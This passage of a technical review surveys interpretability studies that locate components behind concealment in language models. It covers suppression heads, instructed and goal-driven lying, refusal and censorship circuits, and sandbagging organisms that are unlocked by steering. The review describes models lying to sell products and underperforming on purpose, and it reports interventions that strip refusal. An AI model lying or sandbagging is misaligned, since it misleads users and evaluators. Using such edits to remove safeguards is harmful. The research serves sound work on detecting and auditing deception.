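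The choice of attribution method can substantially change the circuit. Li and Subramani found that two methods selected largely different components for the same tasks. All forms of patching also require a contrast pair, so anyone who doesn't know what a model is hiding needs other tools, such as attribution graphs.

### Thirty-five components that suppress an answer

An early search for a concealment circuit used a simpler task than lying. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2-7b-chat to complete sentences such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" truthfully, in one word, without saying a forbidden word. The model could answer "California" when the forbidden word was "Florida", but it usually gave a wrong answer when "California" was forbidden. Llama 2 is several generations old, but few later studies have examined the individual attention heads in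 a concealment circuit in as much detail.

Forbidding the correct word lowered its odds more than a thousandfold on average. The average is this high partly because the researchers kept only facts for which the prohibition lowered the odds at least a hundredfold.

They divided the model's final vector into 1,057 parts: the output of each of the 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks, plus the starting vector. To score a part, they took a run with a harmless forbidden word and replaced that part with its counterpart from a run in which the correct answer was forbidden:

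$$\text{importance}(i) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \mathrm{LO}\Big(r_i^{\text{forb}} + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j^{\text{free}}\Big) - \mathrm{LO}\Big(\sum_{j} r_j^{\text{free}}\Big) \Big]$$

Here $r_i$ is what component $i$ adds at the last position, "forb" and "free" mark the two runs, and LO is the base-10 logarithm of the odds of the correct answer. A negative value means the component suppresses the answer. The strongest head, number 9 in layer 18, scored −0.365, so it alone cut the odds to about 43% of their previous value. The twelfth-ranked component scored −0.061 and cut them to 87%.

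Wang, Wang and colleagues used odds because large changes near 0 and 1 look small when expressed as probabilities. An increase from 99% to 99.9999% is less than one percentage point, but it multiplies the odds by about 10,000.

Replacing the 35 most important components together, 28 heads and 7 MLP blocks, lowered the odds as much as replacing all 1,057. The number was similar for the two larger models in the family, at 36 for the 13-billion-parameter version and 34 for the 70-billion one.

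Components outside the 35 also contribute to suppression. The 35 match the model's normal net level of suppression, but adding more components pushed it above that level, until the lowest-ranked ones, which favor the correct answer, brought it back down. The method also measures only direct effects on the output, so it doesn't count an earlier head that determines which word a suppressor detects. The 35 components are sufficient for the last step of suppression, provided that the rest of the network supplies their usual inputs.

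#### Suppressors that work in different ways

A simple circuit for this task might find the forbidden word in the prompt and lower its score. Some heads behave roughly like this. The ten most important heads directed 19.6% of their attention to the forbidden word on average, compared with 0.9% for the others, and the top head directed 57%. But the twelfth-ranked component, also a head, directed only 0.04%. A head outside the top 35 attended far more to the word, and its weights were also better suited to suppressing whatever it attended to. An auditor who identified suppressors by their attention would therefore include some wrong heads and miss some right ones.

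The suppressors also attended to the forbidden word more when it was the correct answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that at least some of these heads must use information beyond the prohibition. If the heads respond to signs of the correct answer, that would fit the idea that the model retrieves the answer and then suppresses it. The replacement answer also fits this idea, because it was typically the model's next choice after the correct word and that word's near-synonyms, such as "Tennis" when "Football" was forbidden. Despite considerable effort, the researchers could not fully explain what determines where even one of these heads attends.

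Some heads also suppressed words that nobody had forbidden. One head in layer 27 tended to attend to "California" regardless of the instruction. With "floor" as the forbidden word, the model completed the sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge with "California" 96.3% of the time. When the researchers then described the model in its instructions as an assistant "from California", the probability of "California" fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer.

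They used this failure to check the circuit. Restoring the top suppressor head to its activity without the added words raised "California" to 37.3%. Restoring the top three heads raised it to 59.9%, and adding the top four MLP blocks raised it to 94.3%. This is strong evidence that these components caused the error. It also means that the same components can be active when the model has no instruction to withhold the answer.

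The trick also worked on the 13-billion-parameter model. Wang, Wang and colleagues found no version that worked on the largest model, but they had not examined its heads in the same detail. They suggest that stronger models might have cleaner mechanisms, or that whole heads and MLP blocks might be the wrong units for understanding the behavior.

### Twelve heads for instructed lies

To lie, a model must give a false answer as well as withhold the true one. To find where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does this, Huan and colleagues disabled parts of the model at particular token positions and layers. They focused on the formatting tokens between the question and the reply, where the logit lens had shown false candidate answers forming.

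The results suggest that the formatting tokens gather information about the subject, "Australia", around layer 10 and about the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. The last position then seems to read the result at about layer 13. Setting MLP blocks at the formatting tokens to zero disrupted lying when the blocks were in roughly the first 15 layers, and the model often told the truth instead. The researchers therefore treat layers 10 to 15 as critical. For most of these tests they disabled five neighboring layers at a time, so the locations are approximate.

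A language model graded each reply in these experiments on a scale where the truth scored 0, gibberish 3 and a persuasive lie 9. An average of 3 could therefore mean that every reply was gibberish, or that a third were persuasive lies and the rest were true. To resolve this ambiguity, Huan and colleagues checked separately that disabling the early MLP blocks made the model tell the truth.

They then set individual heads to zero. Most heads in layers 13 and 15 had little effect, but a few had a larger one, including head 23 in layer 13 and head 8 in layer 15. To find a set that worked together, they used a greedy search, first choosing the head whose removal reduced lying the most, then the head that reduced it the most in combination with the first, and so on. Removing the 12 heads found this way reduced lying to the model's ordinary error rate.

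General damage to the model can't easily explain that result. The experiment measured the probability of the correct answer, so gibberish would have counted as lying, and a damaged model would rarely happen to say "Canberra". The 12 heads evidently carried something the model needed to obey the instruction to lie, but whether they form a circuit for lying depends on several further questions.

### How far the claim holds

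#### The greedy search

There are about 2.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 12 heads from 1,024, and a greedy search tries only 12,222 sets. Finding a set that works therefore doesn't rule out others that work equally well. The search is also likely to miss two heads that back each other up, because removing either one alone makes no difference.

The search also favors heads that happen to do well on the questions it uses. Huan and colleagues describe no separate test questions for the 12 heads, and they do not compare the result with removing 12 random heads. Most single heads have a weak effect, so 12 random heads would be unlikely to produce the same result, but this does not replace the comparison.

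*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) used a stricter procedure to find the heads that control whether a model reports the position of a change injected into its activity. It selected all the heads jointly and tested them on trials not used in the selection. It also patched in both directions, so that the same heads could switch the report on or off. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this took about 32 heads, or 3.1% of the total.

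#### Zero ablation

Setting a head to zero also removes whatever it contributes on every prompt. The 12 heads might supply something the model needs to follow any unusual instruction. If the word "lie" no longer reached the final position, the model would answer normally and say "Canberra". This explanation fits the finding that blocking attention to the instruction also disrupts lying.

Replacing the heads' output with an average would reduce the problem. Another test would be to remove the heads and ask for "a large Australian city that is not the capital". If the model then answered "Canberra", the heads would be helping it follow instructions in general. Huan and colleagues report neither test. They did check general knowledge after a different intervention, described below, and accuracy on a standard exam fell from 61.3% to 59.4–59.7%, but this provides little evidence about the 12 heads.

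#### The truth-telling control

Huan and colleagues repeated some of the earlier experiments with honest prompts. Disabling the MLP blocks or attention at the formatting tokens had little effect on true answers, so the researchers conclude that the model uses these tokens specifically for lying.

With this control, the result can't distinguish processing for lies from processing for any answer other than the obvious one. An honest answer needs less processing because "Canberra" already ranks first at the question mark and the model only has to repeat it. To lie, the model has to combine the question with an instruction and find a different answer. A fairer control would require the same extra work without dishonesty, as the request for a non-capital city does.

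#### Explicit orders and lies told for a goal

In these experiments, the model lied because the prompt told it to. A model might also lie to achieve a goal, such as selling a product, even if the prompt doesn't mention lying. Since part of the circuit seems to collect the instruction to lie, it might behave differently without that instruction.

Huan and colleagues state that removing the heads also reduces deception in longer and more complex settings, but they give only one example. When asked for an untruthful account of who Jeff Bezos is, the unmodified model described a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads removed, it correctly described him as the founder of Amazon. The answer is longer than one word, but the prompt still asks for a falsehood.

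They did study goal-driven lying, with a salesperson model that knew about its products' defects. But there they used steering, which adds a vector to the stream instead of removing heads:

$$h^{l} \leftarrow h^{l} + \lambda v^{l}$$

The vector $v^{l}$ comes from differences between the model's activity on lying and honest prompts, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Steering at layers 10 to 15 raised honesty from 20% to 60% under an explicit instruction to lie, and it also made the salesperson more honest. In one conversation about a bicycle helmet, the original model played down the risk of an allergic reaction, while the steered model disclosed it in its first answer. That the same steering worked in both settings suggests that explicit and goal-driven lies have something in common in those layers. It doesn't show that they use the same 12 heads, because a vector added to the residual stream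 affects every component that reads from it.

#### Other models

Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where a few heads had most of the effect. They place the critical layers at 13 to 23 in one description of the results and at 10 to 20 in another, so the layers match only loosely between the two models.

These components may be harder to identify in larger models. Pandey studied heads that respond both to false statements and to pressure to agree with a user's mistakes. Replacing the heads' output with averages showed that they were necessary in Mistral-7B but not in Llama models with 70 billion parameters. Copying activity into the same heads still had an effect in the Llama models. Pandey attributes the difference to redundancy, which would mean that removing a small set of heads becomes less effective as models grow.

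### Copying the lie into an honest run

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) replaced the activity of each head in an honest Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its average from lying runs, whereas Huan and colleagues removed heads from a lying model. They also used a different task, in which the model had to say whether statements such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country" were true. They used 20 instructions to lie, with up to 100 statements each.

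Most heads had almost no effect when patched, and those with the largest effects were concentrated in layers 13 to 15. Patching a handful of the top heads together reproduced most of the effect on the margin between "True" and "False", while patching the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. This experiment includes the random comparison that the twelve-head experiment lacked, and it doesn't set anything to zero.

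The two studies therefore point to nearly the same part of the model, using different methods and questions. This is good evidence that something important to instructed lying happens there, but much weaker evidence for a particular circuit. Layers 13 to 15 contain 96 heads, so two searches could both lead to these layers and still select entirely different heads.

#### What the heads might be doing

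Yang and colleagues also tracked how the model represents truth. At each layer, they took the difference between its average activity on true and on false statements, once for honest prompts and once for lying prompts. In the early layers where true and false statements first separate, the two directions were nearly parallel. From about layer 9 they turned apart, and in the late layers they pointed in almost opposite directions. If $c_i$ is the cosine between them at layer $i$, the measure of rotation is

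$$r = \max_{i \in \text{early},\; j \in \text{late}} (c_i - c_j)$$

A complete reversal gives 2, and lying gave an average of 1.45. As the researchers patched more of the top heads into the honest run, the rotation and the shift in the margin between "True" and "False" increased together. They caution that this doesn't prove rotation causes lying, since both could result from something else the heads do.

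We should expect some rotation whatever mechanism produces the lie. Late layers prepare the output, and a model about to lie prepares "False" for true statements and "True" for false ones. Directions computed from the statements' actual truth would therefore reverse in those layers.

The comparison tasks support this caution. In one, Alice and Bob sit facing each other, and the model has to say on which side Bob sees an object to Alice's left. The correct answer reverses the side given in the prompt but involves no dishonesty. Rotation on this task averaged 1.40, almost the same as for lying. Ordinary errors, which the researchers expected to show no rotation, averaged 0.88. A test that shuffled the truth labels found that the rotation for ordinary errors was greater than chance would produce, but the rotation for agreeing with a user's mistakes, at 1.16, was not.

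The heads in layers 13 to 15 might therefore produce any answer that reverses the obvious one. Yang and colleagues patched heads only for lying, so their experiments don't show whether the same heads also handle Bob's point of view.

They did look for signs of the same process in lies told for a goal. One prompt casts the model as a Volkswagen salesman and asks about the company's rigged emissions tests. They trained a classifier to distinguish three kinds of run by the path of the model's activity through the layers. When trained on explicit instructions to lie, it was right 90% of the time on similar prompts and 68% of the time on goal-driven ones, compared with 33% for guessing. When trained on goal-driven prompts, it was right 82% of the time on similar prompts and 76% of the time on explicit instructions. The two kinds of lie evidently produce similar activity, but similar activity doesn't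 establish that they share a circuit. Showing that would require patching or removing the heads involved in one kind of lie while the model tells the other.

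## Confirming a circuit with several methods: refusal and political censorship

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal depends on a single direction in the residual stream, the one that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Removing this direction made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later papers found more than one direction that affects refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 sets of prompts, some harmful and others merely vague or beyond the model's abilities. Adding any of these directions increased refusal in much the same way. But after they removed the direction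 for unsafe requests, models still refused about 30–50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

A direction also doesn't identify a circuit, since many different sets of heads could write along it. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) tried to find the components that carry out the step between recognizing a sensitive topic and choosing a response, a step he calls routing. His earlier study had shown that models can represent political sensitivity without refusing to answer.

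The main case is Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 attention heads. Frank wrote 120 pairs of prompts, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?" He proposes that head 17 in layer 17 acts as a gate. It responds to a signal of political sensitivity that forms in layers 15 and 16, and it activates "amplifier" heads in layers 22 and 23, which push the model towards refusal. Frank is the paper's only author. He has published the code and data, but no other team appears to have repeated his tests on the same models.

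### Four methods in Qwen3-8B

Frank used four methods, each with its own measure of success. They rank the proposed gate very differently.

| Method | Change to the head | What Frank measured | Result for the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output attribution | None | Its direct push towards refusal | 149th, then 292nd |
| Directional intervention | Reverses and enlarges part of its activity | Probability of the control answer | 6th |
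| Swapping | Inserts its activity from the paired prompt | Probability of the control answer | 1st of 10 tested |
| Knockout | Sets its output to zero | Direct push of six later heads | Weakened five of them |

#### Output attribution

Frank started with direct logit attribution, comparing words typical of refusals, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", with the first word of the model's answer to the control prompt. The gate ranked 149th in one screen and 292nd in another. Under four slightly different definitions of the measure, it ranked between 277th and 314th, so the low rank doesn't depend on one choice of words. Keeping only the hundred highest-ranked heads would have excluded the gate.

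The gate rises to second if the ranking includes only heads up to layer 17 and measures how strongly each writes along the direction that separates sensitive from control prompts. Its rank drops when later layers are included because it is compared with more heads, while its own contribution stays the same. An earlier version of the paper treated this drop as a sign that other heads amplify the gate's signal. The later version instead relies on knockouts to show that the amplifiers depend on the gate.

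#### Directional intervention

The next method changes each head's activity along only one direction. Frank found the direction in the head's activity that best reproduces the sensitive-minus-control direction in the residual stream, and applied the removal formula from his earlier study to it. He set $\alpha$ to 5, again above 1, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large, so a strong effect doesn't show that the head's normal activity is necessary. He measured how much this increased the model's probability of giving its Berlin Wall answer to the Tiananmen question.

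Head 7 in layer 22, which Frank eventually classed as an amplifier, had the largest effect, and the gate ranked sixth. Someone relying on this evidence alone would conclude that the amplifier was the most important part of the circuit.

#### Swapping activity

Frank then took the ten heads with the largest directional effects and swapped their activity between the paired prompts. This is activation patching in both directions. Let $\ell(p)$ be the average negative log-probability per word piece of the control answer when the model receives prompt $p$. A lower value means that the answer is more likely. If $s$ is the sensitive prompt, $c$ the control prompt and $h$ the head, the two scores are

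$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\,h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\,h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}$$

The arrow means that the head receives its activity from the other prompt. Frank averages the numerator and denominator of each fraction over all pairs. In his scheme, a gate must score on both measures, while an amplifier scores only on necessity because it strengthens a signal that must start elsewhere.

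The proposed gate scored 1.13% on necessity and 0.34% on sufficiency. For example, suppose the Berlin Wall answer has an $\ell$ of 0.5 after its own question and 3.0 after the Tiananmen question (invented values). Swapping the gate's activity would lower the 3.0 to about 2.97.

Such a small effect could be noise, so Frank multiplied the two scores and compared the product with chance. He simulated chance by randomly reversing the signs of the effects for whole prompt pairs, 10,000 times. The real product was about 70 times the average random one, and no random product reached it, even when he took the best of the ten heads each time. The effect is therefore almost certainly real, but it is small, since about 99% of the difference between the two prompts remains after the swap.

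It is also unclear whether the effect concerns censorship. The control answer is about the Berlin Wall, so if the head merely carries the subject of the question, giving it the activity from the Berlin Wall prompt would make that answer more likely whether or not the model censors anything. However, the gate attends mainly to the politically relevant word in sensitive prompts and mostly to punctuation in control prompts. This counts against the explanation, because a head that copied any subject should attend to "Berlin Wall" too. A more direct check would swap the head's activity between two uncensored topics, where a gate for censorship should have little effect.

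Swap tests can mislead even when they give near-perfect scores. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three models, including Qwen3-8B, rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They trained a small subspace of the residual stream so that swapping it switched the answer between "dog" and "cat", which it did almost perfectly. The same subspace had almost no effect on "fox" and "owl", so it controlled the words "dog" and "cat" rather than applying the rule in general. Frank's gate has passed a milder test of this kind. He found it with 24 prompt pairs and confirmed it on sets of 32 and 120, but all three sets concern Chinese politics.

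#### Knocking out the gate

The last method tests whether the later heads depend on the gate. Frank set the gate's output to zero and measured how much six heads in layers 22 and 23 directly contributed to refusal. The contributions of five heads fell by 5% to 26%, and the sixth rose. For two of the five, the 95% confidence interval only just excludes zero.

Removing any head could disturb later ones, so Frank repeated the test with ten random heads at similar depths, using 20 prompt pairs. Removing the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, while removing a random head weakened them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. Of the four tests, this one gives the best evidence that the gate and amplifiers are connected, although Frank calls the comparison exploratory.

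### The same tests in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B

Frank applied the four methods to two smaller models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. The gate is easier to find in these models because, in each, the same head ranks first in both the directional test and the swaps.

| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed gate | Layer 17, head 17 | Layer 13, head 7 | Layer 13, head 2 |
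| Necessity when swapped | 1.1% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| Later heads weakened by its removal | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

In Phi-4-mini, three of the five heads lost between 6% and 16% of their contribution, a fourth hardly changed, and the fifth, in layer 16, became slightly stronger. Frank interprets this as partial redundancy, because the layer-16 head seems able to push towards refusal without the gate.

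The Gemma result exposes a flaw in the measurement. An earlier version of the paper counted three of five heads as weakened, but two of the five are in layers 8 and 12, before the gate. Activity flows forward through the layers, so removing the gate can't affect those two heads. Their measured contributions changed anyway, probably because the model rescales the whole stream just before it scores the next word, and removing any component alters that rescaling. The later version excludes both heads. Rescaling alone would change every head's contribution by about the same percentage, so it can't explain why the drops in Qwen ranged from 5% to 26%. It could account for part of the smaller changes.

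### From internal effects to generated text

None of these measurements shows that the model stops refusing. Output attribution and knockouts measure what attention heads write to the residual stream, and swaps measure the probability of an answer that Frank supplies. To find out whether the circuit controls concealment, researchers have to let the model write its own reply.

Frank did this first with 30 prompts in Phi-4-mini. The model refused all 30 both before and after he removed the gate. When he intervened on 26 heads together, it still refused 18. A simple automated rule labeled these replies, so he later generated 720 replies to 120 prompts and had two people label the same 198 of them without knowing which heads he had changed. They agreed on 194, and a third rater settled the other four.

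| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals, automated labels | Refusals, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 33 of 33 |
| Gate only | 30 of 30 | 32 of 33 |
| Ten heads in several layers | Not tested | 8 of 33 |
| 26 heads | 18 of 30 | 14 of 33 |

The gate alone has no detectable effect on what the model writes, but the ten-head group has a large effect. For the 15 prompts that raters judged both with and without the ten-head intervention, 11 responses changed from refusal to non-refusal, and none changed the other way. Intervening on ten heads worked better than intervening on 26, possibly because the larger group also included heads that oppose refusal. Frank found evidence of two such opposing groups in Phi-4-mini.

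The human-labeled test has some weaknesses. Frank chose the 198 replies after the first rater had attempted 320 of the 720, though he chose them without regard to their content. More seriously, none of the six conditions changed ten random heads for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect comes from choosing these particular heads. Huan and colleagues' removal of 12 heads to stop lies has the same limitation. The raters also labeled replies only as refusals or non-refusals, and a non-refusal may be evasive or incoherent.

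In Gemma-2-2B, the internal and behavioral results differ more. Its gate has the largest swap effect of the 12 models Frank examined, but when he intervened on the gate's whole group of heads, refusals fell only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, according to automated labels.

#### Why the reply may not change

An internal effect can be too small to change the text, just as head A in the invented patching example closed half the gap without changing the answer. The gate could therefore contribute to refusal in Phi-4-mini even if changing the gate can't prevent refusal. But an engineer who wants to remove the behavior would get the same practical result as if the gate had no effect.

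Frank tested whether the size of an intervention's internal effect predicts the model's text, using 96 replies from Phi-4-mini. For each reply, he compared the refusal label with how far the intervention had shifted the stream along the direction that separates sensitive from control prompts. The correlation was 0.43 across all the interventions, but −0.09 once he removed the average differences between them, with a confidence interval from −0.38 to 0.22. The internal measure distinguished strong interventions from weak ones but did not predict which prompts the model would stop refusing. The −0.09 estimate is imprecise because nearly every reply had the same label under three of the five interventions.

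*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found similar results in models that refuse harmless requests. It patched single attention heads from a prompt the model answered into one it refused. The strongest heads changed the decision in only 3 of 49 cases. On ten harmful requests, none of the 15 heads changed any refusals. The paper suggests that refusal depends on circuits spread over many layers, so replacing one part rarely matters.

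#### What counts as a refusal in Qwen3-8B

Another problem is that Qwen3-8B seldom refuses the political prompts. By automated labels, it refused all eight questions about Tiananmen, one of eight about Falun Gong, and none of the other 104, many of which it answered factually. The average swap effect in Qwen3-8B therefore comes mostly from prompts it didn't refuse. A gate for refusal should have its largest effects on the Tiananmen prompts, but an average over all 120 pairs can't show whether it does.

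Even the number of refusals is uncertain. In a separate run of 120 political prompts, a cautious automated check found nine refusals, while two people independently counted 22 and 44 in the same replies. Many replies evidently fall between a refusal and an answer. Counting refusals can also miss concealment entirely. In Frank's earlier study, refusals by Qwen models fell to zero over three generations while the models increasingly repeated official narratives.

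Frank did change Qwen's text with a broader intervention, subtracting the sensitive-minus-control direction from the residual stream near the layers where the sensitivity signal forms. On the eight Tiananmen prompts, refusals fell from 100% to zero as he increased the strength. This shows that information along that direction influences the reply, but like other steering experiments it doesn't isolate individual heads, so it gives no particular support to the gate.

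### The part that attention heads leave out

Frank's gate and amplifiers are all attention heads, but MLP blocks also push the model towards refusal. In Qwen3-8B, MLP blocks supply about 23% of the direct push over the varied set of 120 prompts and about 61% when the prompts focus on one topic. When Frank swapped the activity of whole MLP blocks, the strongest block had several times the gate's effect on the sensitivity direction, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because a block is much larger than a head. He argues that the gate still matters because swapping it had a similar effect whether a prompt's MLP share was high or low. He doesn't identify what the blocks compute.

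Another study of Qwen3-8B suggests that MLP blocks may matter more than attention heads. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base model to refuse harmful requests in three ways and used activation patching to locate the components responsible. MLP blocks dominated in all three versions. In one, the strongest block had an effect of 0.48, compared with 0.19 for the strongest head.

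This doesn't refute Frank's account. Nguyen and colleagues trained their own versions of the model and studied harmful requests, whereas Frank used political questions. They also searched for components only in the five layers with the largest effects. The effects peaked in late layers, so they probably never tested the gate in layer 17. If the gate starts the process and late MLP blocks produce most of the output, both studies could be right.

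Interventions on MLP blocks also have much larger effects on text than changes to single heads. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) removed 0.1% of the MLP activations in eight models and counted refusals of 100 harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 90% to 34% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper describes the new replies as coherent and useful, but a model that stops refusing doesn't necessarily provide what it was withholding. A stricter score, on which a language model judged how fully each reply complied, rose by an average of only 6% in the Llama models and 31% in the Qwen ones.

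### Larger models

Single heads tend to matter less as models grow. Frank compared small and large models from four families by the strongest effect of any one head under the directional intervention and by the best head's necessity score in the swap test.

| Models | Strongest directional effect | Necessity when swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B to 9B | 8 times weaker | 8.4% to 1.9% |
| Phi-4, 3.8B to 14B | 17 times weaker | 3.4% to 2.6% |
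| Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | 58 times weaker | 2.4% to 1.3% |
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 1.3 times weaker | 1.1% to 3.2% |

The natural explanation is that larger models spread the work over more attention heads, much as Pandey proposed for the heads involved in false statements. Small interventions may still work in these models. Removing 0.1% of MLP activations from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model cut its refusals from 78% to 8%, although the prompts were harmful requests rather than political questions.

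The abstract of *How Alignment Routes* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, describes swapping as "the only reliable audit" for large models. It also reports the same gate-and-amplifier pattern in 12 models from six developers. The second claim goes beyond the evidence. Frank ran all four methods in only three of the models. In the other nine, he ran no knockouts and generated no text to confirm the result. For the comparison across all 12, he chose the tested head with the highest sum of necessity and sufficiency, a rule that selects a head in every model, even if the model has no gate.

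In Llama-3.3-70B, the selected head has a necessity of 2.0% but a slightly negative sufficiency. Frank's definition of a gate requires both necessity and sufficiency, and the later version of the paper no longer calls this head a gate. The swap test therefore still finds heads with measurable effects in large models, but those heads may not work like the gate in Qwen3-8B.

### Whether "circuit" is the right word

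There is some independent evidence that early heads recognize a request and later heads act on it. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) studied harmful requests in six models and divided the heads involved into those that detect harm and those that produce refusal. When the detection heads received their activity from a neutral prompt, the refusal heads' contribution fell by 19.5–34.6% of the difference between the two prompts. The reverse swap raised it by 39.4–70.6%. The pattern held in five of the six models. These effects are far larger than those of Frank's single gate, presumably because the experiment swapped a whole group of heads. However, the experiment measured the refusal heads' contribution, not whether the model refused, and it supports a two-stage pathway in general without confirming any head that Frank named.

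Frank's gate and amplifiers form a circuit in the loosest sense of the term, a connected set of components that influences a behavior. In Qwen3-8B, the knockout results support a connection between them, and the swap results support some influence on the answer. There isn't enough evidence to call them a circuit under stricter definitions. Together they supply under 1% of the direct push towards refusal, so most of that push must come from other components. Removing the gate doesn't stop refusal in Phi-4-mini, the model where Frank tested this most carefully. The single head is better described as one influence on a distributed process.

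There is stronger evidence that the ten-head group in Phi-4-mini is a circuit, because changing it prevented most refusals. Frank would still need to show that changing ten random heads from the same layers doesn't have a similar effect. He would also need to test whether the group is sufficient, by checking that the model's written responses still refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones when only the group is left intact. A circuit made only of attention heads would probably fail this test in Qwen3-8B, where the MLP blocks contribute a lot.

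## Predicting where an intervention will work: deliberate underperformance

In the work on lying and refusal, researchers searched a model for important components and then tested the ones they found. That test is fairly easy to pass, because a search over a thousand heads will usually turn up a few that seem to matter. A harder test is to use a theory of how the concealment works to predict which layers can be changed to restore the hidden ability and where a change will have no effect. Tan, Le and Williams-King tried this for sandbagging in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. In their theory, early layers write a decision to sandbag and a later layer reads it.

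### Models that fail on cue

Tan and colleagues built 48 sandbagging organisms, which are models made to underperform deliberately, from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Thirty-three are of three fairly simple kinds. Three organisms, one per model, have a prompt that tells them to answer wrongly. The researchers trained another fifteen to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password, and fifteen more to answer wrongly when the prompt mentions an evaluation. Each organism therefore has an honest condition and a locked one, in which it underperforms, and its honest score shows that it is able to answer correctly.

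The test had 100 multiple-choice science questions. The password organisms scored 83–98% with the password and 0–4% without it. Scores this far below chance mean these models must use the right answer to avoid it. Most of the organisms triggered by an evaluation scored 20–27% when locked, which is close to chance, and ten of the fifteen gave the same letter to every question. A model can do that without working out the answer, so the two kinds of organism may hide their ability in different ways.

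### The axis and the edit

At each layer $\ell$, Tan and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last position of the prompt for 40 questions in both conditions. They define the sandbagging axis as the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

$$v_\ell = \frac{\bar h_\ell^{\text{honest}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{locked}}}{\big\|\bar h_\ell^{\text{honest}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{locked}}\big\|}$$

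The edit takes a locked run and moves the stream along this axis to its average honest value, $t_\ell^\star = \bar h_\ell^{\text{honest}} \cdot v_\ell$:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + (t_\ell^\star - h_\ell \cdot v_\ell)\, v_\ell$$

For example, if the average honest value is 6 and the current value is −2 (invented numbers), the edit adds 8 along the axis and changes nothing else. Unlike Frank's interventions, which often pushed the stream well past zero, this edit sets the value to one typical of the honest condition. It also uses the same target for every question, so it can't supply the answers. If the model starts choosing the right letters, it must have computed them itself.

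The recovery score $R$ measures how much of the lost accuracy returns:

$$R = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{edited}} - \text{acc}_{\text{locked}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{honest}} - \text{acc}_{\text{locked}}}$$

The Llama-3-8B organism with the instruction in its prompt answered 93 of the 100 questions correctly when honest and 14 when locked. With the edit, it answered 87 correctly, so $R$ = (87 − 14) / (93 − 14) = 0.92. The researchers count an $R$ of 0.7 or more as a success.

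### The window rule

To work out where the edit should succeed, Tan and colleagues split the stream into two parts:

$$h_\ell = s_\ell v_\ell + h_\ell^{\perp}$$

The number $s_\ell$ is the position along the sandbagging axis, and $h_\ell^{\perp}$ is everything else, including information about the prompt. Early layers detect the trigger in $h_\ell^{\perp}$ and write the intent to sandbag into $s_\ell$. A later layer uses both parts to determine the answer and writes it into $h_\ell^{\perp}$. After that layer, the answer can reach the output without passing through the axis.

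Suppose that layers 6, 9 and 12 write the intent and layer 18 commits the answer. An edit after layer 10 fails because layer 12 writes the intent again. An edit after layer 15 works, since layer 18 then reads the honest value. After layer 20 it is too late, because the wrong letter is already in the other part of the stream. The edit should therefore work exactly when

$$\ell_{\text{last write}} \le \ell \le \ell_{\text{first commit}}$$

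where $\ell_{\text{first commit}}$ is the layer whose output the committing layer reads. In the example, the window runs from layer 12 to layer 17. There may also be no window. If some layers still write the intent after others have begun to commit the answer, no single edit can catch everything.

Using the rule on a real model requires estimates of both ends. For the first, Tan and colleagues measured how much each layer of the locked run writes along the axis and took the layer with the strongest write. For the second, they compared the rest of the stream across questions:

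$$\rho_\ell = \frac{\text{average distance between questions that get the same letter}}{\text{average distance between questions that get different letters}}$$

This ratio is near 1 before the model has chosen an answer and falls once the states cluster by letter. The layer with the largest drop is the estimated commit. If a locked organism gives the same letter every time, the ratio is undefined, so the researchers use the honest run instead.

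### How good the predictions were

Editing one layer succeeded in 28 of the 33 organisms, with a median recovery of 96%. On a second set of science questions, editing the same layers succeeded in 25, and the median recovery fell to 82%. Changing one layer is therefore often enough, but these results don't test the prediction, because Tan and colleagues chose each layer by trying the edit on 20 separate questions.

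The prediction test checks whether the layer with the strongest write, which was found without making any edits, predicts the layer where the edit worked best. Across the 33 organisms, the correlation between the two layers was 0.84. In 27 of them, the edit succeeded at the layer with the strongest write. In one Mistral-7B organism, the edit worked at only one layer, the 30th of 32, which also had the strongest write.

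The other end of the window is much less accurate, as a few of the runs show.

| Organism | Strongest write | Estimated commit | Layers where the edit worked | Recovery at the chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction | 14 | 20 | 14–19 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B, evaluation cue | 13 | 17 | 13–16 | 0.95 |
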